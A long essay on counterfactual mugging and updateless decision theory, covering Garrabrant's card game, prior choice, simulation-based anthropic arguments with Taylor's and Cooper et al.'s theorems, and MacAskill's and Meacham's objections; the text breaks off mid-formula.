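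A predictor usually needs much less than a copy of you. It may know exactly how you respond to simple bets without knowing what you would draw if someone handed you a pencil, because those bets involve only a small part of you. That part is your decision procedure, and holders of this view think of it as the thing that chooses. When two calculators both show 56 for 7 × 8, neither has influenced the other. Similarly, paying Omega doesn't cause money to move in another world. The payment and the prediction both depend on the procedure returning "pay".

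This explains how a choice and a prediction can be connected without either causing the other. In Newcomb's problem, that is enough to justify taking one box, since the agent gets the million in the actual world. But in counterfactual mugging, the prize is in a world that the agent knows did not happen. Someone could identify completely with their decision procedure and still think it should try to do well only in the actual world, so giving weight to the heads case needs a separate defence.

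The usual defence is that paying does better on average. A critic can call this circular, because the average includes the heads outcome and the dispute is over whether that outcome should count. Defenders answer that people study decision theory to guide choices they have yet to make, and that a description of the mugging has to include both sides of the coin. If Omega simply asked for $100, with no story about heads, it would be a different problem and nobody would recommend paying. They conclude that the best way of deciding must be the one that does best over all the branches in the problem.

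The critic can agree that the story must include heads, but only as something that might have happened and did not. People can also meet Omega without having thought about any of this beforehand. The defenders' answer is convincing for someone choosing a decision procedure in advance, as a programmer does. It is less convincing for an agent that first considers the question after seeing tails, unless that agent already accepts that it should make the choice it would have wanted to make beforehand.

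Chris Leong and a forum member called Cousin_it independently proposed a variant that makes the loss from updating harder to dismiss. According to LessWrong's reference page on *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while an agent that always refuses gets nothing.

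So an agent that updates does worse here in the actual world, however the coin lands. But paying the $100 gains the agent nothing on the side where it pays. If the coin lands heads, the best-off agent is one that refuses on heads but would have paid on tails, since it keeps the full $10,000. The agent on heads and its counterpart on tails are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that updates can wish that its counterpart would pay and still see no reason to pay the $100.

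### A mugging without Omega

Some people distrust counterfactual mugging because Omega seems to be tricking them. In 2018, Scott Garrabrant devised a card game that involves no trickery. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

You receive a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and you may show it to the other player, who then states a probability *p* that it is high. You lose *p*² dollars. The other player loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² if it is high. Someone who believes the card is high with probability *q* expects to lose (1 − *q*)*p*² + *q*(1 − *p*)², which is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the other player does best by stating the probability they actually believe. The other player understands very well how you think, but is in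 another room and can't see your face. You play once, and your card is low.

If you show it, *p* is 0 and you lose nothing. If you hide it and the other player knows you hide every card, *p* is 0.5 and you lose 25 cents. If you consider only the card in your hand, you should show it. But then the other player knows that you show low cards, so if your card had been high, they would have inferred that from your not showing it, and you would have lost a dollar.

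| Policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show only a low card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Always show | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

(The reference page on *Counterfactual Mugging* has the advice reversed and recommends always showing the card.)

Showing low cards only some of the time doesn't help either. If you show them with probability *r*, the other player responds with *p* = 1/(2 − *r*) when you don't show a card, and your average loss is 1/(4 − 2*r*). This loss increases with *r*, from 25 cents at *r* = 0 to 50 cents at *r* = 1, so UDT never shows the card.

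The game also requires more weight on the counterfactual situation than Nesov's original mugging, where anything above 1% was enough. Hiding a low card costs you 25 cents and would have saved you 75 cents if the card had been high. If you give the high card a weight *w* after seeing a low one, hiding is worthwhile when 0.75*w* exceeds 0.25(1 − *w*), so *w* has to be above 25%.

Garrabrant prefers the card game because you create the mugging yourself by trying to keep a secret. A press officer who denies every false rumour and says "no comment" to the true ones confirms the true ones, so to keep secrets, the officer must also refuse to comment on harmless false rumours. Most people find that policy sensible. But press officers deal with the same journalists every week, and the card game happens only once. If your intuition about secrecy comes from the repeated case, it gives little support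 to hiding a low card in a game you will never play again. The card game removes the suspicion of trickery but does not resolve the disagreement about weighting.

### Who receives the benefit

An updateless agent doesn't always sacrifice its own interests for its other possible selves. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes cases by who gains when the agent chooses from an earlier standpoint. In an *all-upside* case, the agent is better off in the situation it is in. In a *mixed-upside* case, the gain goes to other possible selves, which the agent no longer believes in when it decides.

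The post's example of an all-upside case is Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent faces Newcomb's problem but has more computing power than the predictor, so it can work out the prediction before choosing. If it does so and then treats the prediction as fixed, it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without simulating the whole agent, so it leaves the opaque box empty. If the agent instead settles on taking only the opaque box, without using the prediction it could calculate, it gets the million, and no other possible self loses anything.

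Counterfactual mugging and the card game are both mixed-upside cases. An agent that pays on tails is $100 poorer and knows it. Whether its policy is good depends on the prior weight of the branch where it would have gained. According to the post, a decision theory can handle all-upside cases correctly and still refuse the mugging, and at least one existing theory did. Success in Newcomb-like problems therefore doesn't show that an agent ignores whether a branch is real or counterfactual when weighting it. Support for Nesov's claim has to come from mixed-upside cases, where paying can't be justified without relying on a prior.

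### Which prior

No-mega pays $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. It is especially troublesome for UDT, because an updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega even when it is already facing Omega. No-mega's payment depends on what S returns when Omega asks for money, so the choice affects the No-mega world. UDT therefore keeps that world at its prior weight, as it does the heads world, and the 33% limit on No-mega's probability applies even after Omega has appeared.

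Commenters under *Counterfactual Mugging* have tried to avoid this problem. One suggested that the agent should intend to pay only in exactly the situation Nesov described. This doesn't help, because No-mega predicts what the agent would do in exactly that situation.

A better reply introduces a third being, Metanomega, who rewards people who would have paid. Let *o*, *n* and *m* be the prior probabilities of meeting Omega, No-mega and Metanomega. The agent should pay if 4,950*o* is greater than 10,000(*n* − *m*). If No-mega and Metanomega are equally likely, they cancel out, and the agent should pay however small *o* is.

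The cancellation has to be very accurate, though. If the prior probability of ever meeting Omega is one in a billion, refusing becomes the better policy when No-mega is more likely than Metanomega by only one in two billion. It is hard to see what evidence could support such a precise estimate. It is reasonable to guess that the two are equally likely, but an agent that updates on meeting Omega doesn't have to make that guess.

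One could try to take the prior from the agent's creator. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposes that S should return whatever its creator would have listed for that input, given unlimited time to write a table of the best response to every input. The prior would then be the one the creator held when coding S. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory, and the creator would still have to decide which prior to use.

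The agent also can't just adopt Omega's probabilities. In an example from the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Omega asks you for a dollar and says it would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4 (it is 3). One commenter thinks you should consider how Omega came to choose that statement. Another objects that stability concerns the agent's own prior, and that some of these deals are bad. If Omega asks for $10 in return for a million dollars in a world to which your prior gives one chance in a million, the prize is worth $1 by your prior, and you have no reason to pay $10 just because Omega once thought that world likely.

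But the same commenter later accepts that Omega's method of choosing matters too. If Omega searches for complicated falsehoods to use as its "coin", you should never pay, even when you can't tell whether the statement is true. If it uses a process equally likely to produce truths and falsehoods, you might pay even after it happens to produce an obvious falsehood, as part of a policy that does well on average. You can't work out which of these Omegas to expect just from being updateless.

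### Possibilities the prior left out

All this assumes that the prior contains the situations the agent will meet. *Embedded Agency* points out that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An agent that is smaller than the world around it can't do that, so it has to be able to think of new possibilities as it goes along. If it has never conceived of Omega, its prior doesn't determine how it should respond to Omega's offer.

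*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that such an agent should revise its prior when it becomes aware of something new. An agent that updates learns that one of its existing possibilities is false, whereas an open-minded agent constructs a new prior over a larger set. An agent that hears about counterfactual mugging for the first time could give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each in its new prior and pay, even though it knows that the coin landed tails.

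Other people can exploit the agent by choosing which possibilities to bring to its attention. Someone who wants its money might mention Omega and keep quiet about No-mega. The post shows that when an agent can become aware of new possibilities, it cannot in general both follow policies that are optimal ex ante and be safe from exploitation. Resistance to exploitation is one of the advantages people claim for updatelessness, so this result substantially weakens the case for it.

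A prior that never changes can be expensive too. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) begins with an Omega that repeatedly mugs the agent over a single coin toss. With Nesov's stakes, agreeing to each request has an expected value of $4,950 under the prior, so the updateless agent pays every time. After fifty requests, it has lost $5,000 on a coin it has known all along landed tails. Its reason for the fiftieth payment is as good as its reason for the first, which defenders can take as consistency and critics as a sign that something has gone wrong.

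Soto is more doubtful about what updatelessness can achieve in dealings between several agents. Suppose two agents each demand a share of $100 and get nothing if their demands total more than that. Each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will demand only $40. By its own prior, each does best to demand $60, which has an expected value of $48, rather than a safe $40. Both therefore commit to $60 and get nothing. If one had waited to find out what the other was like, it could have got $40, but an opponent who foresaw this could have demanded $60 and been sure to get it.

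A defender can say that a good prior already takes such dangers into account. A critic in the discussion *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* accepts that this helps but replies that "eventually your prior needs to end", and expects that to happen long before the agent knows enough to commit itself forever with any confidence.

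## The view that you may be the simulation

On a third view, the agent asks whether it is standing in front of Omega or running inside Omega's prediction, which Dai's agent never does, and finds that it can't tell. If Omega predicts your choice by running your decision procedure on the words you are about to hear, the procedure runs on those words twice, once in the real room and once in Omega's computer. Even if you cared enormously about being the real one, updated on all your evidence, and counted only what your choice causes, you would still have a reason to pay, because you could be the simulation, and the simulation's choice causes Omega to hand out the prize.

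Aaronson proposed this view in 2005 as a way of taking one box in Newcomb's problem without believing that the future affects the past. He defined "you" as "anything that suffices to predict your future behavior". He argued that a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. Pinching yourself can't prove that you are real, since the simulation pinches itself too. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, trace the idea to Aaronson and to a 2006 paper by Radford Neal on anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that one exists or is in a certain position.

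### Newcomb's problem from inside the prediction

Let *q* be a CDT agent's credence that it is the simulation, and suppose the agent cares how much money the real copy ends up with. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes Omega to fill the opaque box, which is worth $1,000,000 to the real copy. If it is the real copy, taking one box forgoes $1,000. So it should take one box when *q* × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *q*) × 1,000, that is, when *q* exceeds 1/1,001. For an agent that thinks it equally likely to be either copy, the expected value of taking one box is $499,500 higher than that of taking both.

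Counterfactual mugging works the same way. Suppose Omega runs the simulation only if the coin lands heads, and tells the simulated agent that it landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" is either real, with the coin on tails, or simulated, with the coin on heads. These cases were equally likely beforehand and the agent hears "tails" in both, so paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. The agent has updated on hearing "tails", but this didn't rule out heads. Its credence *q* plays the same role as the weight *w* does for an updateless agent.

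This view changes Nesov's story slightly. In his version Omega never lies, but the Omega inside the simulation announces tails when the real coin shows heads. If we stipulate that you *know* the coin landed tails, that is a different case, and this view gives you no reason to pay in it.

The agent can pay even if it strongly prefers being real to being a simulation. Its credence in being real is 1 − *q* whatever it decides, so any value it places on being real cancels out when it compares paying with refusing, as *K* did before.

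The same doubt applies to the CDT agent that was editing itself at 7:00 to include an exception for predictions made at 6:30. If Omega predicts by simulation, it has to simulate the 7:00 edit to work out from the 6:30 code what would happen at 8:00, so the agent doing the editing may be the simulated one. If it is, writing code that pays raises the expected prize by $5,000, and if it is real, the same code costs it $50 on average. With equal credence in each, the agent expects to gain $2,475 by leaving the exception out, so it does.

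In Fallenstein's purple star case, if the coin lands tails, Omega would have to simulate someone who looks up and sees an ordinary Alpha Centauri. Anyone who sees an ordinary Alpha Centauri and gets the offer should then be about 99.9% confident of being that simulation, and should choose destruction for the sake of the real humanity outside. If that conclusion seems mad, it counts against this view as much as against Dai's.

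### Dividing belief between copies

So far, any credence in being the simulation was enough if it was above a small threshold. When the possible gain and loss are closer in size, the agent needs a rule for setting that credence. The credence is a *self-locating belief*, which is a belief about which of several indistinguishable instances, times or places is one's own. There are rival rules for forming such beliefs.

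Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time. Omega can reach that accuracy by tossing a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random, and on tails, it simulates you and acts on the result. You could therefore be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. *Thirding*, which LessWrong writers usually call the self-indication assumption (SIA), makes your credence in each position proportional to the expected number of instances of you there, which gives one third each. *Halfing* keeps your credence in tails at 50% and splits it equally between the two tails positions, so your credence in being simulated is a quarter. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, remembers no earlier waking, and has to say how likely heads is.

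Thirding and Halfing both favour one box when the prize is a million dollars, but they disagree when it is $2,500. Ex ante, taking one box is then worth 0.75 × 2,500 = $1,875, and taking both is worth 0.25 × 2,500 + 1,000 = $1,625. A CDT agent that uses Thirding compares 2,500/3 = $833 with two thirds of $1,000, or $667, and takes one box. One that uses Halfing compares $625 with $750 and takes both. Only Thirding gets this bet right, and it does so for any prize, because its break-even point is $2,000, the same as in the ex ante calculation.

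The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver's route has two junctions that look identical, and on reaching one, the driver can't remember whether they have already passed the other. Exiting at the first junction is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver can only choose a single probability *p* of continuing, which applies at both junctions.

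Before setting off, the driver has an expected payoff of 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*². This is largest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A driver with this plan always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so Thirding gives a credence of 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. A CDT driver at a junction then compares the expected payoffs of exiting and continuing *here*, assuming that the plan holds at the other junction.

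| Choice at this junction | If it is the first (3/5) | If it is the second (2/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

Continuing at the first junction is worth 2 because the driver then exits at the second with probability 1/3 and drives on with probability 2/3. Exiting and continuing are therefore worth the same, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Their value of 8/5 is higher than the 4/3 expected at home because it averages over junctions, which counts trips that reach the second junction twice, and those are the only ones with a positive payoff.

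An easy mistake is to also count the effect of the choice twice. Suppose the driver keeps the credences of 3/5 and 2/5 but assumes that changing *p* here changes it at both junctions. The value becomes 3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*), which is largest at *p* = 1/3, so the driver abandons a good plan. Thirding already counts every junction, so it has to be paired with a theory that, like CDT, credits each choice only with its effect at one of them.

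### Taylor's theorem

Jessica Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, showed that the driver's case is typical. In her setting, an agent with no memory moves through a series of states until the game ends, choosing each action based only on what it sees in the current state. "Cartesian" means that the modeller specifies in advance what counts as the agent and what counts as the world, so in Newcomb's problem the modeller has to mark Omega's simulation as a copy of the agent. The setting then covers counterfactual mugging and Newcomb's problem with opaque or transparent boxes.

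A policy is *self-consistent* if a CDT agent that expects to follow it, and sets its credences by Thirding, never expects to gain by deviating from it. Taylor proved that every policy with the highest ex ante value is self-consistent. UDT's policy is one of these, so a CDT agent that is unsure where it is can always follow it without expecting to do better by deviating.

The driver's case illustrates the proof. If the plan shifts slightly towards continuing, its ex ante value changes in proportion to the gain from continuing at each junction, weighted by the probability of reaching that junction and added up. At the first junction, continuing is better than exiting by 4 − 3*p*. At the second it is worse by 3, and the driver gets there with probability *p*. The total is 4 − 6*p*, which is the slope of 4*p* − 3*p*² and is zero at *p* = 2/3. A driver at a junction adds up the same gains but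 weights them by credences, which are the original weights divided by 1 + *p*. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the total, so any improvement the driver could see at a junction would also have been visible at home.

The converse of the theorem is false, since a self-consistent policy need not be optimal. If the driver's payoffs are changed to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both, the best policy is always to continue, which earns 2. But a driver whose policy is always to exit is certain to be at the first junction, and expects to exit at the second and get 0 if it continues now. So the driver exits and gets 1. Continuing a quarter of the time is also self-consistent, although it is the worst possible policy, with an ex ante value of 7/8. Taylor compares this to a cooperative game in which the players are stuck in a bad equilibrium because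 no one gains by changing strategy alone.

This is a serious gap in Nesov's claim. A driver who always exits sees nothing to gain by acting differently at any one junction, but would change the policy if they could choose all of it before the trip. Uncertainty about where it is lets a CDT agent follow the updateless policy, but isn't enough to make the agent choose it.

### Predictions that are not copies

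Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved a version of the theorem for exact copies. Cooper and colleagues ask how far it extends when the things that depend on your choice, which they call *dependants*, are not copies, such as a clumsy predictor or a twin who merely thinks like you. A *dependence function* F gives each dependant's policy for any policy the agent might have. They measure ex ante value evidentially, by conditioning on the agent's policy. If Omega predicts from your DNA at birth, a causal theorist planning at any later date would still plan to take both boxes, and Cooper and colleagues' results don't vindicate that plan.

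Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. A sleeping drug makes Theodora face the choice twice without remembering, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

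F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

Theodora isn't copying anybody, but the same function would result if at each waking she simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority choice five times in six. So Dorothea can reason as if this were happening, with six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Thirding then gives her a credence of 6/7 that she is simulated, and she has three self-consistent policies: never cooperating (worth about 2.08 ex ante), cooperating about 36% of the time (1.68) and cooperating about 88% of the time (2.19). The last is the best policy available and the middle one is the worst.

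Cooper and colleagues prove that a model of this kind exists exactly when F can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions with no negative coefficients. When such a model exists, every policy with the highest ex ante value is self-consistent. Some quite simple functions fail the condition. Suppose a dependant cooperates with probability 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the agent cooperates. The dependant is then certain to defect when *p* is 0 and certain to cooperate when *p* is 1/2. If it based its choice on a finite number of simulated choices, it would have to defect whenever they were all defections, as they always are when *p* is 0. But they might also all be defections when *p* is 1/2, so it could not be certain to cooperate then.

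In the second version of the example, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, so she actually cooperates with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. She expects the probability that Theodora cooperates at both wakings to be the same, so F(*p*) at each waking is the square root of 0.8*p* + 0.1. Dorothea's ex ante value is 2.1 + 0.8*p*, so she should always cooperate, but no finite set of simulations produces a square root.

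Cooper and colleagues have two ways round this that still use simulations. If F is continuous, they can approximate it with more and more simulated choices, and some sequence of self-consistent policies converges on the ex ante best ones. In the twins' case, with enough simulations, always cooperating is the only self-consistent policy. The convergence result is weaker than it sounds, because an approximation can stay close to F while fluctuating a lot, and each fluctuation can create a self-consistent policy unrelated to the original problem. The second way is to model only what happens when the agent changes its policy slightly, which works exactly when F is differentiable. The agent then has to treat its policy as evidence about the number and kind of simulations, but not as a cause of them.

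*Generalised Generalised Thirding* (GGT) drops the simulations altogether. Suppose the agent shifts its policy π a small step ε towards some action *a*. A dependant's policy moves as well, and GGT describes the movement with a target policy τ(*a*) and a weight ρ for how fast the dependant moves towards it:

F(π + ε(*a* − π)) ≈ F(π) + ερ(τ(*a*) − F(π))

The agent's credence in being a given dependant in a given state is proportional to the dependant's weight ρ times the number of times the agent expects that state to occur. The agent also assumes that if it is that dependant, choosing *a* makes the dependant act according to τ(*a*). An exact copy has weight 1 and does whatever the agent does, which gives ordinary Thirding.

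A weight of 0.8 works for the drugged Dorothea, and a weight of 2 works for Theodora. Theodora acts twice, so Dorothea's credence in being herself is 0.8/(0.8 + 4) = 1/6. If she is herself, she loses 2 by cooperating. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the chance of cooperation at both wakings by 0.2, and that cooperation is worth 3. Her expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.2 × 3 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates.

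The central theorem is that when F is differentiable, a policy is self-consistent under GGT exactly when no small shift towards any action raises the ex ante value at first order. All the best policies meet this condition, but bad ones may too, as with the driver.

The match breaks down if F jumps, as it does when a predictor fills the box only for people who are *certain* to take one box, because none of these constructions then applies. For some problems with jumps, Cooper and colleagues prove that the ex ante best policy is not self-consistent under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. The theory must give some credence to being an exact copy that might exist, and treat that copy's action as depending on one's own. It must also give no credence to situations that have no chance of arising.

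The results also assume that copies randomise independently. For example, you are offered two boxes at $1 each and may buy one or neither. The predictor has simulated you and put $3 in the box that the simulation didn't buy, or in a random box if it bought neither. If you and the simulation can toss separate coins, buying a box at random earns 50 cents on average. If your coin always matches the simulation's, you always buy the empty box, so the best policy is to buy nothing. But a CDT agent that expects to buy nothing reasons that each box has an even chance of holding $3, so if it is real, it would gain 50 cents on average by buying one. If it is the simulation, its choice doesn't affect the payoff, because the real copy won't buy. An agent with any credence in being real therefore has a reason to buy a box, contrary to the best policy.

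### Two simulations and a losing bet

A LessWrong commenter tried to refute the view with a bet that loses money. Omega asks for $101 on tails, and on heads it pays $100 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Paying therefore loses 50 cents on average. But Omega runs two simulations on heads instead of one, so your credence that you are a simulation should be 2/3. The expected gain from paying is then two thirds of $100, or $66.67, and the expected loss is a third of $101, or $33.67. It seems you should pay, even though anyone who did so repeatedly would go broke.

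The view's defender replied that two simulations can't each win the prize alone. If Omega acts on one of them chosen at random, each simulation's choice is worth only $50. Two thirds of that is $33.33, which is less than $33.67, so you refuse. The exact difference, a third of a dollar, is the 50-cent loss divided by 1.5, the average number of instances of you that hear "tails".

That reply is right for an Omega that picks a simulation at random, but other arrangements give different results.

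| When Omega pays on heads | Self-consistent chances of paying | Best ex ante |
|---|---|---|
| If a simulation picked at random pays | 0% | 0%, worth $0 |
| If both simulations pay | 0%, 50.5% or 100% | 0%, worth $0 |
| If at least one simulation pays | 49.5% | 49.5%, worth about $12.25 |

When Omega needs both simulations to pay, the commenter's calculation is correct for an agent that expects to pay. Each simulation's refusal would lose the whole $100, because the other simulation is going to pay. The agent therefore keeps paying and losing 50 cents. This doesn't contradict the theorems, since refusing is self-consistent too. Paying is the bad equilibrium again, and the agent can avoid it only by comparing whole policies, as UDT does.

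(The last row depends on the simulations randomising separately. If they always do the same thing, the number of simulations makes no difference to the prize, and an agent should never pay.)

### Predictors that run no simulation

The simplest form of this view does not apply to every predictor. If a friend guesses that you will order the soup, that gives you no reason to wonder whether you exist only in your friend's head. The first commenter under Aaronson's post objected that Omega may only need to model a small part of your brain.

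Aaronson answered that you could base your choice on anything you liked, such as whether the names from a childhood memory have an odd number of letters. Anyone who can reliably predict the choice must then be able to predict everything it might depend on, a task he called "you-complete". Another reader doubted that people, with their limited computing power, can really base a choice on any aspect of their experience. The commenter who raised the original objection pointed out that if Aaronson's argument became famous, a predictor would only have to check whether you had read it and agreed. Many people do seem to decide about Newcomb's problem in roughly that way, which makes them easy to predict without simulation.

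Another case from the same LessWrong exchange separates simulation from prediction. Omega predicts your choice in the mugging by a method that creates no copy of you. Separately, your penniless friend Bill simulates you hearing "tails" whenever the coin lands heads. You have good reason to think you might be a simulation, but Bill's simulation doesn't affect what Omega pays. A CDT agent therefore refuses to pay, although paying is still worth $4,950 ex ante. Being unsure whether you are real gives a CDT agent a reason to pay only if the simulated copy's choice causes the prize.

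Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even when nobody runs a simulation, because anything certain to act as you do should be treated as a copy. GGT shows that the mathematics allows this, but it is much less clear that the resulting numbers are beliefs. Theodora's behaviour fits three simulations per waking, but it fits four just as well if she ignores one of them. Dorothea's credence in being simulated then rises from 6/7 to 8/9, while her self-consistent policies stay the same. GGT likewise allows infinitely many sets of weights for each problem. If I ask how likely it is that I am in London, I expect one answer, which I am not free to choose. Credences that can vary like this look more like a method of getting ex ante answers out of CDT than like beliefs about where one is.

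### Agents that can tell they are real

Cooper and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins who wear different-coloured shoes, so each can see which twin she is. If she gives credence only to positions that fit what she sees, she is certain that she isn't her sister, and under CDT she defects. To keep the match with ex ante value, they let the agent give credence to being a dependant that sees something else, and apply GGT separately to each thing the agent might observe. The theorem then still holds, but only because the agent gives credence to being someone whose shoes are a different colour from the ones it sees itself wearing.

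Omega can avoid the problem by simulating everything you see, including a green light that would otherwise shine only in the real room. But an Omega that reasons about your code could work out, without simulating anything, that you will take both boxes once you see proof that you are real, and so leave the opaque box empty. An agent that relies on doubt about whether it is real is therefore better off without such proof. If Omega hasn't yet made its prediction and the agent expects to receive proof tomorrow, it has a reason to edit itself tonight so that the proof won't change its choice. The agent is therefore reflectively stable only if it is sure it will stay in doubt or already ignores the evidence that would end that doubt.

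### Simulations that care only for themselves

In the comments on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, lecture notes that reuse his argument, one reader asked what the simulated you will find when it opens the box. Another asked why the Predictor wouldn't end the simulation as soon as it had its answer. Aaronson had dealt with the matter in 2005 by assuming that, even if you are simulated, your goal is to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world.

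Without that assumption, the argument fails at any credence short of certainty. Suppose the agent cares only about money that it will itself receive, and a simulation receives none. If it is simulated, neither choice gains it anything, and if it is real, taking both boxes gains it $1,000. The expected advantage of taking both is therefore $1,000(1 − *q*), which is positive even when *q* is 99%. In the mugging, it keeps its $100 for the same reason. CDT and Thirding don't settle whether it is reasonable for a simulation to care about the real copy's bank balance, which is a question about values. A selfish agent that foresees Omega's visit can still gain by rewriting itself the night before, since the real agent will spend the money, but this is the precommitment argument again, with the same cut-off.

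## The view that an agent who knows it is real should act on it

A fourth view is that you should keep your $100 if you know that you are real and that the coin landed tails. You can be sure of both if you know that Omega predicts your choice without simulating anyone, and then all you have to decide is whether to hand over the money.

If you pay, you lose $100 and nobody gains anything. The $10,000 was on offer in a situation that never arose, so your refusal doesn't deprive anyone of it. A horse may have had an even chance before the race, but once it has lost, a gambler no longer values the ticket at half the prize. Agents gather evidence to make better choices, so they need a very good reason to set some of it aside just when it would change their choice.

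The philosopher William MacAskill turned this thought into a principle, *Guaranteed Payoffs*, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). It requires an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff to choose the act with the highest payoff. In counterfactual mugging, that act is refusing, so anyone who pays on tails has to reject the principle. Pointing to the ex ante value of $4,950 doesn't answer it, because the principle doesn't involve probabilities.

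### Good dispositions and irrational acts

People who refuse to pay can agree that payers do better on average. They take this to show what sort of agent it is good to be, not what it is rational to do. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz calls it standard lore among decision theorists that being irrational is sometimes better for you. In one of his examples, Stormy knows about an indiscretion of Donald's and is considering blackmailing him. Once she has made the threat, Donald does better to pay than to expose her, because exposing her would make his own secret public. She can foresee this, so she threatens him. If everyone knew that Donald would expose a blackmailer whatever the harm to himself, she would leave him alone.

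It could be rational to turn yourself into someone who pays Omega, but still irrational to pay. Similarly, if someone offered you a million dollars to believe that 7 × 8 is 54, you would have an excellent reason to acquire the belief, even though it would be false.

MacAskill complains that people who defend behaviour like paying conflate assessing acts with assessing characters, rules or ways of deciding. The best of one need not go with the best of another. In chess, for example, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who wants to win relies on rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out early. A defender of paying who finds a way of deciding that earns a lot still has to argue that each act it leads to is right.

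### Agents who cannot bind themselves

In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne gave a general defence of rational agents who predictably end up badly off. In Meacham's retelling of their main example, which involves no predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one at a time, at ever shorter intervals, and finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which is worth 10 to her.

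Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. So if Eve's other choices don't depend on this one, she is better off taking the piece in front of her, whatever she does about the rest. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after the first hundred pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

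Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne don't fault Eve's reasoning. They hold that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind", and that this inability is not a defect of rationality. You can defend refusing to pay Omega in the same way. You would have bound yourself to pay if you had heard of the game before the toss, but Nesov stipulates that you hadn't.

The underlying idea, which Meacham calls the *Binding Principle*, is that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. By binding, he means having extra options, each of which leads directly to the outcome of a whole plan. Extra willpower wouldn't help Eve, because an agent that always follows its decision theory can't carry out a plan that the theory will later recommend abandoning.

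The principle favours EDT over CDT, although it was not proposed for that purpose. Suppose the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees every time and expects to gain $7 overall. An EDT agent prefers winning $2 to winning $1 if told it will win, and losing $1 to losing $2 if told it will lose. It therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and expects to lose $7 overall.

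Arntzenius used this case to show that EDT agents don't always end up richer than CDT agents. But an EDT agent that can bind itself will commit to betting on the Yankees before the predictor speaks, so under the Binding Principle its losses don't count against EDT. Binding doesn't help a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem if Omega made its prediction before the agent was born, so ending up with only $1,000 still counts against CDT.

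The Binding Principle also affects whether a decision rule is *self-recommending*, a notion from Brian Skyrms that is close to reflective stability. A rule is self-recommending if it ranks no other way of choosing above its own. EDT fails this test when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and CDT fails it in Eve's case. Both pass if the agent can bind itself, so under the Binding Principle these failures would not count against them.

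Meacham concludes that philosophers should reject the principle. He compares it with a defence of CDT in a case where Death is waiting in whichever of two cities he predicted you would visit. CDT gives unstable advice there, because as soon as you settle on one city, the other looks safer. Some defenders answer that the trouble disappears if you can choose by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. The coin raises your chance of survival to a half, but it changes the problem. An agent that can bind itself is likewise in a different situation from Eve's, so the fact that she would have done well with that ability doesn't answer the objection that she does badly without it.

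He accepts a weaker principle, on which a theory bears no blame for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. But some theories do avoid these results. *Cohesive decision theory*, which Meacham constructs to make the point, tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do. A comprehensive strategy CS assigns an act to every decision problem, and its value is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

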